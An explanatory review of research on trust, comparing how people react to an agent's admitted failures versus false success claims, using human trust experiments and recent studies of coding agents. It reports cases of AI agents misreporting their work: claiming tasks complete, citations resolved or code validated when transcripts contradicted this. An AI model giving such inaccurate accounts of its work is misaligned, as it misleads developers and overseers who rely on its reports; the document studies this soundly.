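# Do users judge a machine's false success claims more harshly than its admitted failures?

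## Admitted failures and false success claims that users discover

People tend to trust a machine less after it fails, and how much less may depend on what it reported about the failure. Psychologists who study trust between people distinguish competence violations, where someone lacked the skill or knowledge to do a thing, from integrity violations, where someone was dishonest or disregarded a principle. Dishonesty often reduces trust more, since people infer more about someone's character from one lie than about their skill from one mistake. The distinction now matters for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users and then report on their own work. An agent that has not finished a task can admit it or falsely report success. Whether users judge a machine's false report as harshly as a colleague's is an empirical question.

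Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to rename a setting in 15 files, and the agent changes only 14. The agent could describe this work in three ways, with the same code delivered each time. If it names the unchanged file in its closing message, this is an admitted failure. If it describes the renaming without giving a count, and the developer later comes across the old name, this is a silent failure. If it reports that all 15 files now have the new name, and the developer builds on the work and finds the unchanged file a week later while tracing a crash, this is a discovered overclaim.

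Real cases are similar. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that reported "7 locations updated" in a web application, including a small explanatory pop-up on a chart button. The agent had written the pop-up and imported it into the chart's file, but never added it to the button. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, sorted agents' reports on incomplete file reviews into almost the same three groups, which they call admission, omission and explicit overclaim. However, their benchmark doesn't include a user finding out, which is what matters for trust.

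### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control the party. A developer who is willing to accept the 15 files without opening them trusts the agent in this sense.

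Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the party being trusted. A developer can overestimate or underestimate an assistant's trustworthiness. Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness into three components. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do the other person good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the other person finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether a party's actions match its words. An overclaim is almost by definition a mismatch between words and actions, so it looks like an integrity violation before anyone has asked what caused it.

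Machines fit this scheme imperfectly. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See matched ability with performance (what the automation does), integrity with process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). Process leaves out honesty, since an algorithm can suit a task badly without anybody having lied. Lee and See had in mind autopilots and plant controllers, which don't write confident summaries of their own work. They held that automation has only the intentions its designers built into it, but that people may attribute intentions to it as it grows more sophisticated and takes on human traits such as speech.

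Some philosophers go further and deny that the word trust applies to AI at all. As Baltes and colleagues summarise the argument, current AI is not conscious, so it makes no sense to speak of it betraying anyone. Others defend trust in AI by adapting the philosophical theories. The empirical question can be studied without settling this dispute, because Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to a party that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition, and experimenters can measure what users perceive.

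Reliance is what users do, that is, whether they delegate the next task, accept the result or check it. Lee and See argued that trust influences reliance without fully determining it, since workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also affect it. Baltes and colleagues criticise software engineering research for treating the rate at which developers accept generated code as a measure of trust, and note that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants and use them anyway. A developer might trust the agent much less after the missing file and still hand it the next 15, because doing them by hand would take all afternoon. Another whose trust hasn't fallen might check every file because the company requires a review. Mayer and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to measure trust with a questionnaire and risk-taking through behaviour, and they counted monitoring as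 a sign that a person is not taking the risk.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis that users judge a false success claim more harshly than an admitted failure combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

Users who discover a false success claim may see it as dishonesty, or they may see it as a bug. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, distinguishes functional badness, where a machine is broken or performs poorly, from moral badness, where it violates a norm, and notes that people can disagree about which kind a given behaviour is. She showed 28 interviewees an invented exchange in which a chatbot wins three coin tosses in a row against a user and denies cheating. Twenty called the behaviour bad. Their descriptions ranged from a mild "run-around" to predatory deception, and some interviewees blamed the programmers, or the user for being silly enough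 to gamble with an AI. The sample is small and the exchange was made up, but the study shows that experimenters can't assume participants will interpret a machine's behaviour the same way, so they need to ask participants what they think happened.

Another claim is that users lose more trust when they discover a false success report than after a competence violation that did the same damage. This extra loss of trust is the integrity penalty. Mayer and colleagues' account of ability offers one reason to expect it. Ability is specific to a domain, so a developer who learns that the agent is bad at finding configuration files need not doubt its arithmetic. A false report can cast doubt on every later task, because each one also ends in a report.

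The hypothesis also holds that trust stays down longer after a false success claim than after an admitted failure. Testing this requires measuring trust repeatedly over a run of later tasks, ideally ones that the agent completes and reports correctly. If each good report restores the same amount of trust after either kind of failure, trust that fell further will take longer to recover, even though the false claim did not slow the rate of recovery. An experimenter therefore has to compare the rate of recovery as well as how long trust takes to return to its old level.

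Finally, trust should be harder to repair after an overclaim than after an admitted failure. Trust repair is what someone says or does to restore trust after a violation, such as an apology, a denial, an explanation or compensation. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of apologies by machines from 2020 to 2023 and lists twelve possible components of an apology, including accepting responsibility, explaining the behaviour, promising reform and offering to put things right. Most of these are statements, and a developer has more reason to believe them from an agent that was candid about the missing file than from one that falsely reported success. That reasoning is plausible, but it may not hold if users see a machine's apology as a formula in either case. Repair can also be partial. *AI Apology* cites a 2017 study in which an apology restored an agent's likeability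 but did much less for its perceived intelligence.

### Why the everyday comparison misleads

A developer who has experienced both an admitted failure and a false success claim may well report being angrier about the false claim. That report is weak evidence that the dishonesty caused the extra anger, because the two events differ in at least three ways.

| | False statement | Who reveals the gap | Delay and damage |
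|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted failure | None | The agent | None from relying on the report |
| Silent failure | None | The user | Depends on what the user assumed and did |
| Discovered overclaim | "All 15 files updated" | The user | A week of work built on a missing change |

The hypothesis concerns the false statement, but the other two differences could lower trust without it. A user who finds a failure without being told about it learns that failures can go unnoticed, and may wonder how many others have. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) had users rate many kinds of agent failure, and they tended to rate failures as more severe when they could see less of the agent's behaviour. Hidden failures may therefore seem worse than visible ones even if the agent doesn't lie about them.

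Damage also matters in its own right. Yang and colleagues describe how it builds up when the recipient of a false report accepts incomplete work without checking it and carries the mistaken assumption into later steps or another agent's work. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. Trust was lowest, at 3.10 on a five-point scale, when the agent emailed a professor, an action that other people see and nobody can undo. Checking a final assignment for submission had nominally higher stakes but did not produce the same drop, apparently because the students could verify the result. With five tasks and 20 students, the study cannot isolate the cause. But trust still varied considerably with the kind of consequence, even though the researchers did not vary the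 honesty of the agent's reports.

The silent failure helps separate these differences. It involves no false statement, like the admitted failure, but the user has to discover it, as with the overclaim. If an experimenter also ensures that the silent failure and the overclaim are discovered on the same day and lose the developer the same week of work, they differ only in the false statement. Suppose, using invented figures, that users rate their trust at 5.0 on a seven-point scale after the admitted failure, 4.0 after the silent one and 3.4 after the overclaim. The everyday comparison, between the admitted failure and the overclaim, gives a gap of 1.6 points. Of that gap, 1.0 lies between the admitted and silent failures, neither of which involves a false statement. The false statement accounts for the remaining 0.6.

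Even that figure depends on how users interpret the silence. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change a person's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true. A closing message that accurately lists 14 changed files and says nothing more is an example. Smyth and colleagues treat omissions as misleading for the same reason and count them together with explicit overclaims. If users in the experiment see the silence as concealment, their trust after the silent failure will already include some penalty for dishonesty, and the 0.6 will be too small. It would help to add a version in which the agent reports 15 files, then corrects itself a week later, before the developer has noticed anything. This would keep the false statement, the delay and the damage, and change only who reveals the error.

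Records of agents in use or on benchmarks are also harder to interpret because the quality of the underlying work varies, whereas the 15-file example holds it equal by design. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files that agents had to review. Runs that admitted incomplete coverage missed 76.8% of the defects, compared with 58.2% for runs that falsely claimed a complete review and 42.0% for runs that did not mention the gap. This was partly because admissions were more common in a task where the defects were harder to spot. A researcher who compared users' trust after such reports would be comparing honest reports of worse reviews with false reports of better ones, and could miss a real integrity penalty.

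### Misjudged work and misreported records

The agent can end up giving the developer the same false statement for different reasons. It may have searched for the old setting, missed a file that spelled it differently, and so miscounted. In that case it honestly reported the result of a botched search, and the fault is one of competence. Or it may have reported 15 files even though its log shows an error in writing the fifteenth, so that the report contradicts its own records.

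Yang and colleagues similarly separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go further than the evidence allows, and they caution that a claim can lack support without being false. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 work reports they sampled. One agent in their collection merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a code repository and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project) it was supposed to update had not changed. That episode looks almost entirely like a misjudgement. Some of the reports in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, are harder to excuse. One model called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations resolving, one round after receiving feedback that there were no matching citations. In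 other reports, models vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

Some cases fall in between, as when an agent hands part of the job to a second agent and repeats that agent's claim of success without checking it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges this habit in its own model Claude Opus 5. In a person, it would be seen as carelessness, and people disagree, even when they are judging each other, about whether carelessness about the truth is a fault of skill or of character.

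A user who could read the log still would not know whether the agent meant to deceive. Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim when the agent's own transcript contradicts it, and they deliberately infer nothing about motive. They suggest that training may have rewarded convincing summaries whether or not the work was done, or that the agents always did the work they reported during training and so never learned to distinguish claiming from doing. Neither explanation requires an intent to deceive, and both make the developer partly responsible. Users may also hold the developer partly responsible. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager whose decision seems to contradict earlier ones. Employees question the manager's integrity until they learn that the order came from the manager's superiors. A user who believes that a company trained its agent to sound successful could likewise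 excuse the agent and stop trusting the company.

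## Job candidates accused of incompetence or dishonesty

People face the same uncertainty about causes when they judge one another. A wrong tax return looks the same whether the person who prepared it didn't know the tax code or decided to cheat. Psychologists call an observer's conclusion about the cause an attribution. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) varied the attribution while keeping the error constant, and asked what the accused person should then say. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. Apologies restored cooperation after a player had exploited a partner, but participants in another experiment thought better of a fictitious senator who denied taking a bribe than of one who admitted it. Kim and colleagues suspected that the best response depended on whether the accusation concerned competence or integrity.

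### A misfiled tax return

The 200 participants, all business students, played a manager who had to fill a post for a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which a recruiter tells the candidate, Ms Ballou, that according to her references she filed a return in her last job that understated a client's capital gains. In half of the films the references say she didn't know the relevant tax codes, and in the other half they say she did it on purpose. The recruiter has only this hearsay as evidence. Ballou then either accepts responsibility, apologises and promises that it won't happen again, or denies the accusation and blames office politics. The four versions, all played by actors, were otherwise identical. Participants rated her competence and integrity on seven-point scales, along with their willingness to take a risk on her, to hire her and to give her responsibility.

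A pilot with 71 other students stopped the film before Ballou could answer, so it comes close to measuring the integrity penalty alone. Willingness to hire her fell by 2.0 points after the accusation of ignorance and by 2.8 after the accusation of dishonesty, but willingness to take a risk on her fell by 1.5 points in both groups. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar pilot with 36 students and nearly the reverse result. Willingness to take a risk fell by 1.4 points after the accusation of dishonesty and by 0.8 after the accusation of ignorance, while willingness to hire fell by about 1.5 points in both groups. The accusation of dishonesty hurt at least as much on each measure, but the extra drop ranged from about zero to 0.8 points. The groups were small, and neither team tested whether one drop was reliably larger than the other. Ignorance of tax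 law is also about the worst lack of skill a tax accountant could have, which may have narrowed the gap.

When Ballou was accused of ignorance, she got a higher integrity rating if she apologised (5.32) than if she denied it (4.27). The reverse was true when she was accused of intent, with 2.73 for an apology and 4.39 for a denial. The pattern was weaker for hiring, and there was no reliable sign of it in willingness to take a risk.

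The candidate's answer hardly changed how skilled she seemed. Participants rated her competence at about 4.5 whether she admitted ignorance or denied it, so admitting it helped her by making her seem more honest. Ratings of her integrity statistically accounted for the whole effect of matching the response to the accusation, both on hiring and on the responsibilities participants would give her. If users treat agents the same way, an agent that names the file it missed will not look more capable for it, but users may believe its next report more readily.

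Kim and colleagues argue that the reversal occurs because an apology both confirms guilt and promises better conduct. People readily believe that someone will learn the tax code, so after a competence violation the promise outweighs the admission. They are slower to believe that someone who cheated will become honest, so in that case the admission matters more.

### When the truth comes out

Hearsay about a former job may never be resolved, but a developer can check a machine's claim by opening the fifteenth file. A second experiment, with 444 students, came closer to the developer's situation. After watching the same film, participants read a ruling from the state accountancy board that either cleared Ballou or found her guilty. The table compares mean ratings from the first experiment, which left the question of guilt open, with those from participants in the second who read the guilty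 ruling.

| Accusation and response | Integrity, guilt open | Hiring, guilt open | Integrity, guilty ruling | Hiring, guilty ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Ignorance, denial | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Intent, apology | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Intent, denial | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

The candidate who denied a mistake made through ignorance and was then found guilty is the closest match to a machine whose false success claim is discovered. She had done the work badly, she said she hadn't, and a document proved her wrong. Participants rated her integrity two points lower than that of the candidate who admitted the same mistake, and their willingness to hire her was 1.4 points lower. They rated her competence almost the same (4.10 for her, 4.30 for the other candidate). After her false denial, they thought her about as dishonest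 as the candidate who had confessed to filing a false return on purpose.

Some of that gap may come from the wording of the ruling. The board reported evidence of "malfeasance" whichever accusation participants had heard, and the word suggests deliberate wrongdoing. Participants who had heard Ballou apologise for not knowing the codes had a milder explanation available, unlike those who had heard her deny everything. About a quarter of the participants also wrongly answered at least one question checking whether they had taken in the accusation, the response and the verdict.

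A less expected result in the hiring column is that, after a guilty ruling, it made almost no difference whether Ballou had acted from ignorance or from intent: 4.21 and 4.07 if she had apologised, 2.85 and 2.82 if she had denied it. Whether she had told the truth about the error mattered far more than what had caused it. This supports the idea that a false report reduces trust beyond the effect of the failure it hides. It fits less well with the idea that any dishonest act reduces trust more than any incompetent one.

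Kim and colleagues instead emphasised that when Ballou had cheated on purpose, lying about it afterwards did not lower her perceived integrity (2.72, against 2.63 for a confession). They called such lenient treatment of liars irrational. A more charitable reading is that participants who already believed she had falsified a return learned little about her honesty from one more lie. The lie did make them less willing to hire her.

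When the board cleared Ballou of cheating, participants who had heard her falsely apologise for it rated her integrity at 3.39, compared with 5.30 for those who had heard her deny it. When she was accused of ignorance instead, a needless apology did not lower her integrity rating. A chatbot that gives way whenever a user objects, even when it was right, could also be judged to have less integrity.

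### Shifting the blame and refusing to answer

In *When More Blame is Better than Less*, Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006) showed 189 students versions of the accountant's interview in which the candidate always apologised, but blamed either herself or outside circumstances. Taking the blame repaired trust better after a competence violation, while blaming circumstances repaired it better after an integrity violation, even though observers have more reason to doubt such an excuse from someone they think dishonest. An agent takes the blame if it says it searched carelessly, and blames circumstances if it says a faulty tool returned a success message for a file that wasn't saved. The study suggests that the excuse would help most when the developer suspects deceit. The agent's excuse might also be true, and the developer could confirm it from the log.

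Ferrin and colleagues added a candidate who neither admits nor denies the accusation, saying that the matter is complicated and should stay between her and her old firm. This reticence differs from a silent failure, where nobody has yet asked the agent anything. Among 102 American graduate students, reticence about an accusation of ignorance left the candidate's integrity rating at 4.17, about the same as a denial (4.21) and below an apology (4.98). When the accusation was of intent, an integrity violation, reticence (3.57) rated below a denial but above an apology (2.22). That result doesn't support the claim by Dirks, a co-author of all three papers, in Washington University in St. Louis' *Asking forgiveness is not always as easy as saying ‘I’m sorry’* that silence is the worst option "in all situations".

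Ferrin and colleagues use experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert to explain why reticence does so little good. His results suggest that people believe a statement as they understand it, and reject it only afterwards, if they have the time and motivation. Someone who hears an accusation therefore starts out believing it, and a refusal to answer gives them no reason to stop. By the same account, a busy developer who reads in a success report that all 15 files have the new name would believe it first and look for reasons to doubt it later, if at all.

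Their other experiment is closer to an overclaim than the tax return is, because the violation was itself a false statement that other people relied on. In it, 241 students in Singapore watched television reports about a chief executive who asks his employees to take a 10% pay cut and pledges to give up shares worth about a tenth of his own pay. The employees agree, largely because of the pledge. A month later, a newspaper reports that he received the shares anyway, because his contract did not allow them to be taken away. He knew this when he made the pledge in one version but not in the other.

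The integrity penalty is clear here. Among participants who read that the chief executive had apologised, willingness to take a risk on him averaged 3.70 if he had made the pledge in ignorance and 2.39 if he had known it was empty. The words of the pledge and the money at stake were the same in both versions. The gap shrank to 0.6 when he denied the accusation and to 0.2 when he refused to comment. Compared with an apology, both responses raised his average rating if he had known and lowered it if he had not. His competence ratings barely differed between the versions. The result may be clearer than in the accountant's case partly because a chief executive can misread a share contract and still run a company, whereas an accountant who doesn't know the tax code can't do her job.

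The article also told readers whether the error would reflect a lack of integrity or a lack of competence. A developer who finds the unchanged file isn't told which it was. The experiment therefore shows how people respond once they attribute a false statement to dishonesty, but not how often they would do so unprompted, for a person or for a machine.

### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

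The usual explanation comes from research on how people form impressions of one another. Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed in 1979 that people hold unspoken assumptions about what someone with a given trait can do. In their account, people assume that a skilled person can do well or badly at a hard task, depending on effort and circumstances, but that an unskilled person can't do well. They therefore treat one success as strong evidence of skill and learn little from one failure. They also assume that honest people don't lie, but that dishonest people often tell the truth when it benefits them or someone is watching. A single lie is then much stronger evidence about a person's honesty than a single true statement. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston later asked people how likely an honest, dishonest, intelligent or stupid person was to act out of character, and their answers fitted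 this pattern.

Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov, in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, attribute both halves of the pattern to perceived frequency. People give more weight to behaviour they think is rare, and they think brilliant performances and immoral acts are both rare. On this account the asymmetry can change, because people would give less weight to a kind of dishonesty they came to regard as common.

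Smaller lapses may also matter less. Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017), in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, point out that most earlier research used extreme traits or acts. In four studies with 409 participants in total, they asked about moderate ones. People thought a fair person was more likely to sometimes act unfairly than an unfair person was to act fairly, and they made the same kind of allowance for competent people. They also thought sincere people might well cover for a friend. The studies measured expectations about behaviour, not loss of trust. But if people expect honest colleagues to be a little dishonest now and then, they may see a false "all 15 files updated" as closer to covering for a friend than to falsifying a tax return.

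People who doubt someone's honesty may also doubt their skill. *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,418 participants, in which immoral acts lowered people's estimates of ability more than failures lowered their estimates of morality. The accountant's interviews give this little support. Participants who had heard her answer the accusation of intent rated her competence above 5.6, no lower than students in the pilot had rated it before any accusation. This may be because falsifying a tax return convincingly takes some skill.

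### The same asymmetry in numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how a lie can outweigh a mistake without any bias on the part of the person judging. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that an agent is competent. A competent agent fails 20% of the time and an incompetent one 60%. After one failure, the probability that the agent is competent is

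(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75.

Suppose the developer is also 90% sure that the agent is honest. An honest agent makes a false success report 5% of the time, by mistake, and a dishonest one 50%. After one false report, the probability that the agent is honest is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.045 / 0.095 = 0.47.

The developer started out equally confident in the agent's competence and honesty. Belief in honesty falls further because a false report is ten times as likely from a dishonest agent as from an honest one, while a failure is only three times as likely from an incompetent agent as from a competent one. An admitted failure also lowers belief in competence to 0.75. But it raises belief in honesty slightly, to 0.94, because it is an accurate report, and an honest agent reports accurately 95% of the time, compared with 50% for a dishonest one.

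Belief takes longer to recover after the false report, but only because it starts from a lower point. Each success doubles the odds that the agent is competent, since competent agents succeed 80% of the time and incompetent ones 40%. Each accurate report multiplies the odds that the agent is honest by 1.9, which is nearly as much. Belief in competence rises back above 0.9 after two successes, while belief in honesty needs four accurate reports. The developer also has to check each of those reports to know it was accurate.

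Now suppose that even honest agents misjudge their own work and make false success reports 30% of the time. The same false report then lowers belief in honesty only to

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.32 = 0.84.

A machine with a reputation for misjudging its own work may therefore escape the suspicion of dishonesty that would fall on a person, but the developer won't necessarily keep relying on it. If honest agents are wrong 5% of the time, she would expect about 10% of reports to be false before the incident and 29% after it. If they are wrong 30% of the time, she would expect 32% before and 33% after. In the second case, she hardly changes her mind about the agent's character, but she had more reason to check its work from the start. An experimenter who measured only the drop in trust would call her forgiving, even though her trust fell so little because it was already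 low.

People's judgments can follow a similar course, even though people don't carry these probabilities in their heads. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes experiments in which participants repeatedly predicted how far another person would go to avoid harming someone. A Bayesian model, which changed beliefs more when they were less certain, accounted for 87% of the variation in predictions in the laboratory and 76% online. The same line of research suggests that a bad impression need not be permanent, because people revise their beliefs faster about someone who behaves badly than about someone who behaves well. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* contrasts this finding with older evidence that bad acts weigh more. A lie could therefore reduce trust greatly at once and still leave people willing to change their minds. Only repeated measurement can reveal this, as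 in the money games that researchers later used.

### Confessing only when challenged

Suppose the developer finds the unchanged file and tells the agent that its report was false. The agent agrees, apologises and offers to finish the job. This is an apology after an accusation, like Ballou's, and it comes too late to count as an admitted failure because the developer already knows. Based on Ballou's interviews, its effect should depend on whether the developer attributes the false report to a mistake or to dishonesty. If she thinks the agent miscounted, an apology that takes the blame should help. If she has seen in the log that the agent received a write error and reported success anyway, the apology confirms her suspicion. Candidates who apologised for intentional wrongdoing had integrity ratings below 3, both while their guilt was in doubt and after a board had confirmed it.

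Sticking to the false report would probably be worse than confessing late. Denial helped a candidate accused of cheating as long as there was room for doubt, but an unchanged file leaves no doubt that the agent's report was false. Once the board had found the candidate guilty, a denial did no more for her perceived integrity than a confession, and it lowered willingness to hire her from 4.07 to 2.82. A late confession may therefore keep the developer using the agent without convincing the developer that it is honest.

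This may not fully carry over to a working relationship. Participants judged a stranger once, over harm done to someone else's client. A developer may have months of good results to weigh against one false report, and she is the one who lost a week to it. Kim and colleagues expected their findings to hold in longer relationships, but they also cite a 2002 experiment in which admitting an opportunistic act restored cooperation better than denying it after short interactions, while denial could work better after longer ones.

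In all of these films, the recruiter brought up the misfiled return first, and the candidate was only answering a question. Admitting her ignorance raised Ballou's perceived integrity by about one point while guilt was in doubt and by two points after a guilty ruling. Had she raised the matter herself, she might have earned more credit for candour, or she might have raised a doubt the recruiter would never have had. An agent that names the unchanged file in its closing message could likewise earn credit or raise a doubt.

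## A money game in which one player had lied

Participants in the accountant's interviews judged a stranger only once, so the interviews can't show whether a lie keeps trust down for longer. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, measured trust repeatedly. They had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a money game with a partner who treated them badly in the first two rounds and fairly in the rest. The partner also made false promises to half of the participants before the bad rounds. This is the closest test of how long a lie damages trust between people, because the partner made the same moves with and without the lies, and participants showed their trust by risking money.

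### Seven rounds with a scripted partner

In each round the participant got $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. She could also split it evenly, but few did. If she passed it, the $6 became $18, and the partner chose how much to send back. Passing makes sense mainly for someone who expects more than $6 in return, so experimenters use it as a measure of trust.

The partner was fictitious. Whatever the participant did, the partner returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Participants saw the partner's decision even in rounds when they had kept their money, so everyone had the same information about how the partner behaved.

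Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a handwritten note in which their partner promised to return $12. The second note said that this time the partner would "really" do it. The other participants got a sheet on which the partner had declined to write anything. Before round 3, the partner either promised to return $9 every time from then on, apologised for taking so much, did both, or wrote nothing. These combinations made eight groups of 30 to 39 people.

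The passing rates below are calculated from the average earnings in the paper, because the two players together make $18 when the participant passes and $6 when she doesn't. The long-run rates are projections from the researchers' statistical model. The final rating averages the answers to four questions about the partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability, where 7 is the most favourable.

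| Notes before rounds 1 and 2 | Note before round 3 | Passed, rounds 1–2 | Passed, rounds 3–6 | Passed, projected long run | Final rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45% | 57% | 89% | 3.48 |
| None | Promise | 50% | 86% | 90% | 4.77 |
| None | Apology | 32% | 62% | 92% | 3.99 |
| None | Both | 58% | 79% | 86% | 4.85 |
| False promises | None | 71% | 36% | 52% | 2.21 |
| False promises | Promise | 65% | 47% | 60% | 2.65 |
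| False promises | Apology | 62% | 39% | 58% | 2.31 |
| False promises | Both | 69% | 50% | 73% | 2.64 |

### Equally wary at first

The effect of the lies is easiest to see in the two groups that heard nothing before round 3. The lies worked at first. In round 2, the model's estimate of the passing rate was 35 percentage points higher for the deceived group. In round 3, after two betrayals, both groups passed at the same rate. Then, while the partner behaved well, the deceived group's passing rate was lower than the other group's by 15 points in round 4, which could be chance, 30 points in round 5 and 36 points in round 6.

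In the invented Bayesian example, recovery took longer after a false report only because belief started lower. Here the two groups started level in round 3 and recovered at different rates. But passing is a yes-or-no choice, so similar passing rates can hide different levels of distrust. Haselhuhn, Kennedy and colleagues (2015), in *Gender differences in trust dynamics*, ran a similar game without lies, and only about 15% of participants passed after two bad rounds. If passing was as rare in the 2006 experiment, the deceived participants could hardly have passed much less than the others, even if they trusted their partner less. Schweitzer and colleagues also asked participants after every round how much they trusted the partner, and their model gave nearly the same results for these ratings. This makes it more likely that the lies slowed the recovery itself.

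Participants' trust ratings also mostly matched their choices, which lessens the worry that people might rely on someone they don't trust. Only 24 of the 262 participants ever reported more trust in a round when they kept the money than in one when they passed it.

Part of the passing may still have been strategic. In the 2015 experiment, the partner kept everything for three rounds, then apologised, promised to change and behaved fairly. By the sixth round, passing had returned to about 83%, almost exactly its starting level, which repeats the finding that trust can recover after bad moves alone. But passing dropped to 56% in the seventh round, which participants knew was the last. Some had apparently expected the partner to play fairly only while more rounds remained. Schweitzer and colleagues found a similar drop in their last round.

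They conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". The evidence for "never" is weaker than for a gap in round 6, because it rests on the model's projection beyond the rounds that anyone played. The projected gap is 37 points with a standard error of 17, so a lasting difference of a few points would also fit the data. Recovery can also be incomplete without a lie. Esterwood (2023) reports in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* that no repair message fully restored a robot's perceived ability or integrity after three mistakes.

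The partner made the same moves whether or not they had lied, but deceived participants lost more because they passed more often in the bad rounds. Among participants who heard nothing from the partner afterwards, those who had been deceived averaged $1.60 a round in rounds 1 and 2, compared with $3.10 for those who had not. The deceived participants had also been expecting $12. A larger loss could slow the recovery of trust even if people didn't mind the lie. However, Schweitzer and colleagues observed that participants who passed early, and therefore lost money, tended to regain trust faster. This may only be because more trusting people tend both to pass early and to regain trust quickly.

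Lying would have made the partner more money only at first. On average across all the groups, a real partner would have earned about $7 more from deceived players in the first two rounds, but about $10 less from them in the next four.

### Promises and apologies after a lie

A promise before round 3 raised passing in that round by 58 points among participants who had not been deceived, but by only about 7 points among those who had. Deceived participants who received both a promise and an apology passed 50% of the time over the next four rounds, still less often than undeceived participants who received neither (57%). A developer deceived by an agent might similarly discount its promise to check its work next time.

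When the player had not lied earlier, the promise mostly sped up recovery. By round 6, fair conduct alone had brought people who received no promise nearly level with those who received one, and the projected long-run rates are almost the same.

The apology alone had no reliable effect, whether or not the partner had lied. This seems to conflict with the accountant's interviews, where an apology helped after a competence violation, but Ballou also promised that the error wouldn't happen again, and that promise may explain much of the benefit. The partner in the game apologised for taking the money but didn't mention the false notes, give an explanation or offer to pay the money back. *Apologies Repair Trust via Perceived Trustworthiness and Negative Emotions* cites other trust-game experiments in which people who received an apology trusted their partner more afterwards.

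The groups were also too uneven to rule out a modest benefit. The four groups without lies went through the same first two rounds, yet their passing rates already ranged from 32% to 58%. The researchers ran the two apology-only groups later, which may have added to the differences.

### Believing that character can change

People also differ in how readily they trust again. Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010) tested whether this depends on their beliefs about moral character in *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*. Participants first read an essay arguing either that character can change or that it can't. Their partner in the game then kept the money a couple of times in a row, apologised and promised to be more trustworthy, according to *I'm sorry, I've changed, I promise*, a news article about the experiment from the Association for Psychological Science. Participants who had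 read that people can change were more likely to trust the partner again at the end.

This shows that more of them recovered, but not that they recovered faster. Testing that would require comparing the groups round by round. Also, the breach was a selfish move, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same belief helps after a lie.

*Beyond Belief* (2008), an earlier working paper by Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Laura Kray, did involve a lie, and in that study believing in change made people less forgiving. Participants learned that the other side in a negotiation had deceived them. Those the researchers had led to believe that negotiating ability can change lost trust, while those led to believe it is fixed discounted the news and kept their first impression. Believing in change may therefore make people more willing to revise an impression in either direction. A user who expects each new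 version of an agent to behave differently might both lose and regain trust quickly, but that is a guess based on experiments about human character and skill.

### Broken promises and false reports

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, introduced the 2006 experiment with a story about a borrowed DVD. In one version, a friend forgets to return it to the rental company. In the other, he says he has sent it back, but you later see it on top of his television. His claim is false when he makes it, as is an agent's report that all 15 files have the new name when some don't. The players in the experiment instead received promises about their partner's future moves, which could have been sincere when written.

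That doesn't necessarily make an agent's false report look worse. An agent can miscount files, but a player who promises $12 and keeps all $18 is unlikely to have made a mistake, especially twice in a row. The experiment therefore largely removes the question of whether the falsehood was deliberate, which a developer has to answer before she can feel deceived. The game most closely resembles a case where an agent reports success, is told that the file is unchanged, and then falsely claims to have fixed it.

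The comparison group differs from an admitted failure too. A partner who writes nothing and keeps the money resembles a silent failure, except that the fault is greed, not lack of skill. No partner warned the participant in advance that the money wouldn't come back. *Truth or Consequences* (Brandts and Charness, 2003) included something closer to such a warning. One player announced a move that was either favourable or unfavourable to the other, then made that move or a different one, so the same outcome could follow a true message or a false one. The other player could then respond with a punishment or a reward. Players punished an unfavourable move substantially more often when it followed a deceptive message. This fits the hypothesis that candour softens the response to a bad outcome, but the study measured punishment after one exchange, not how trust recovers.

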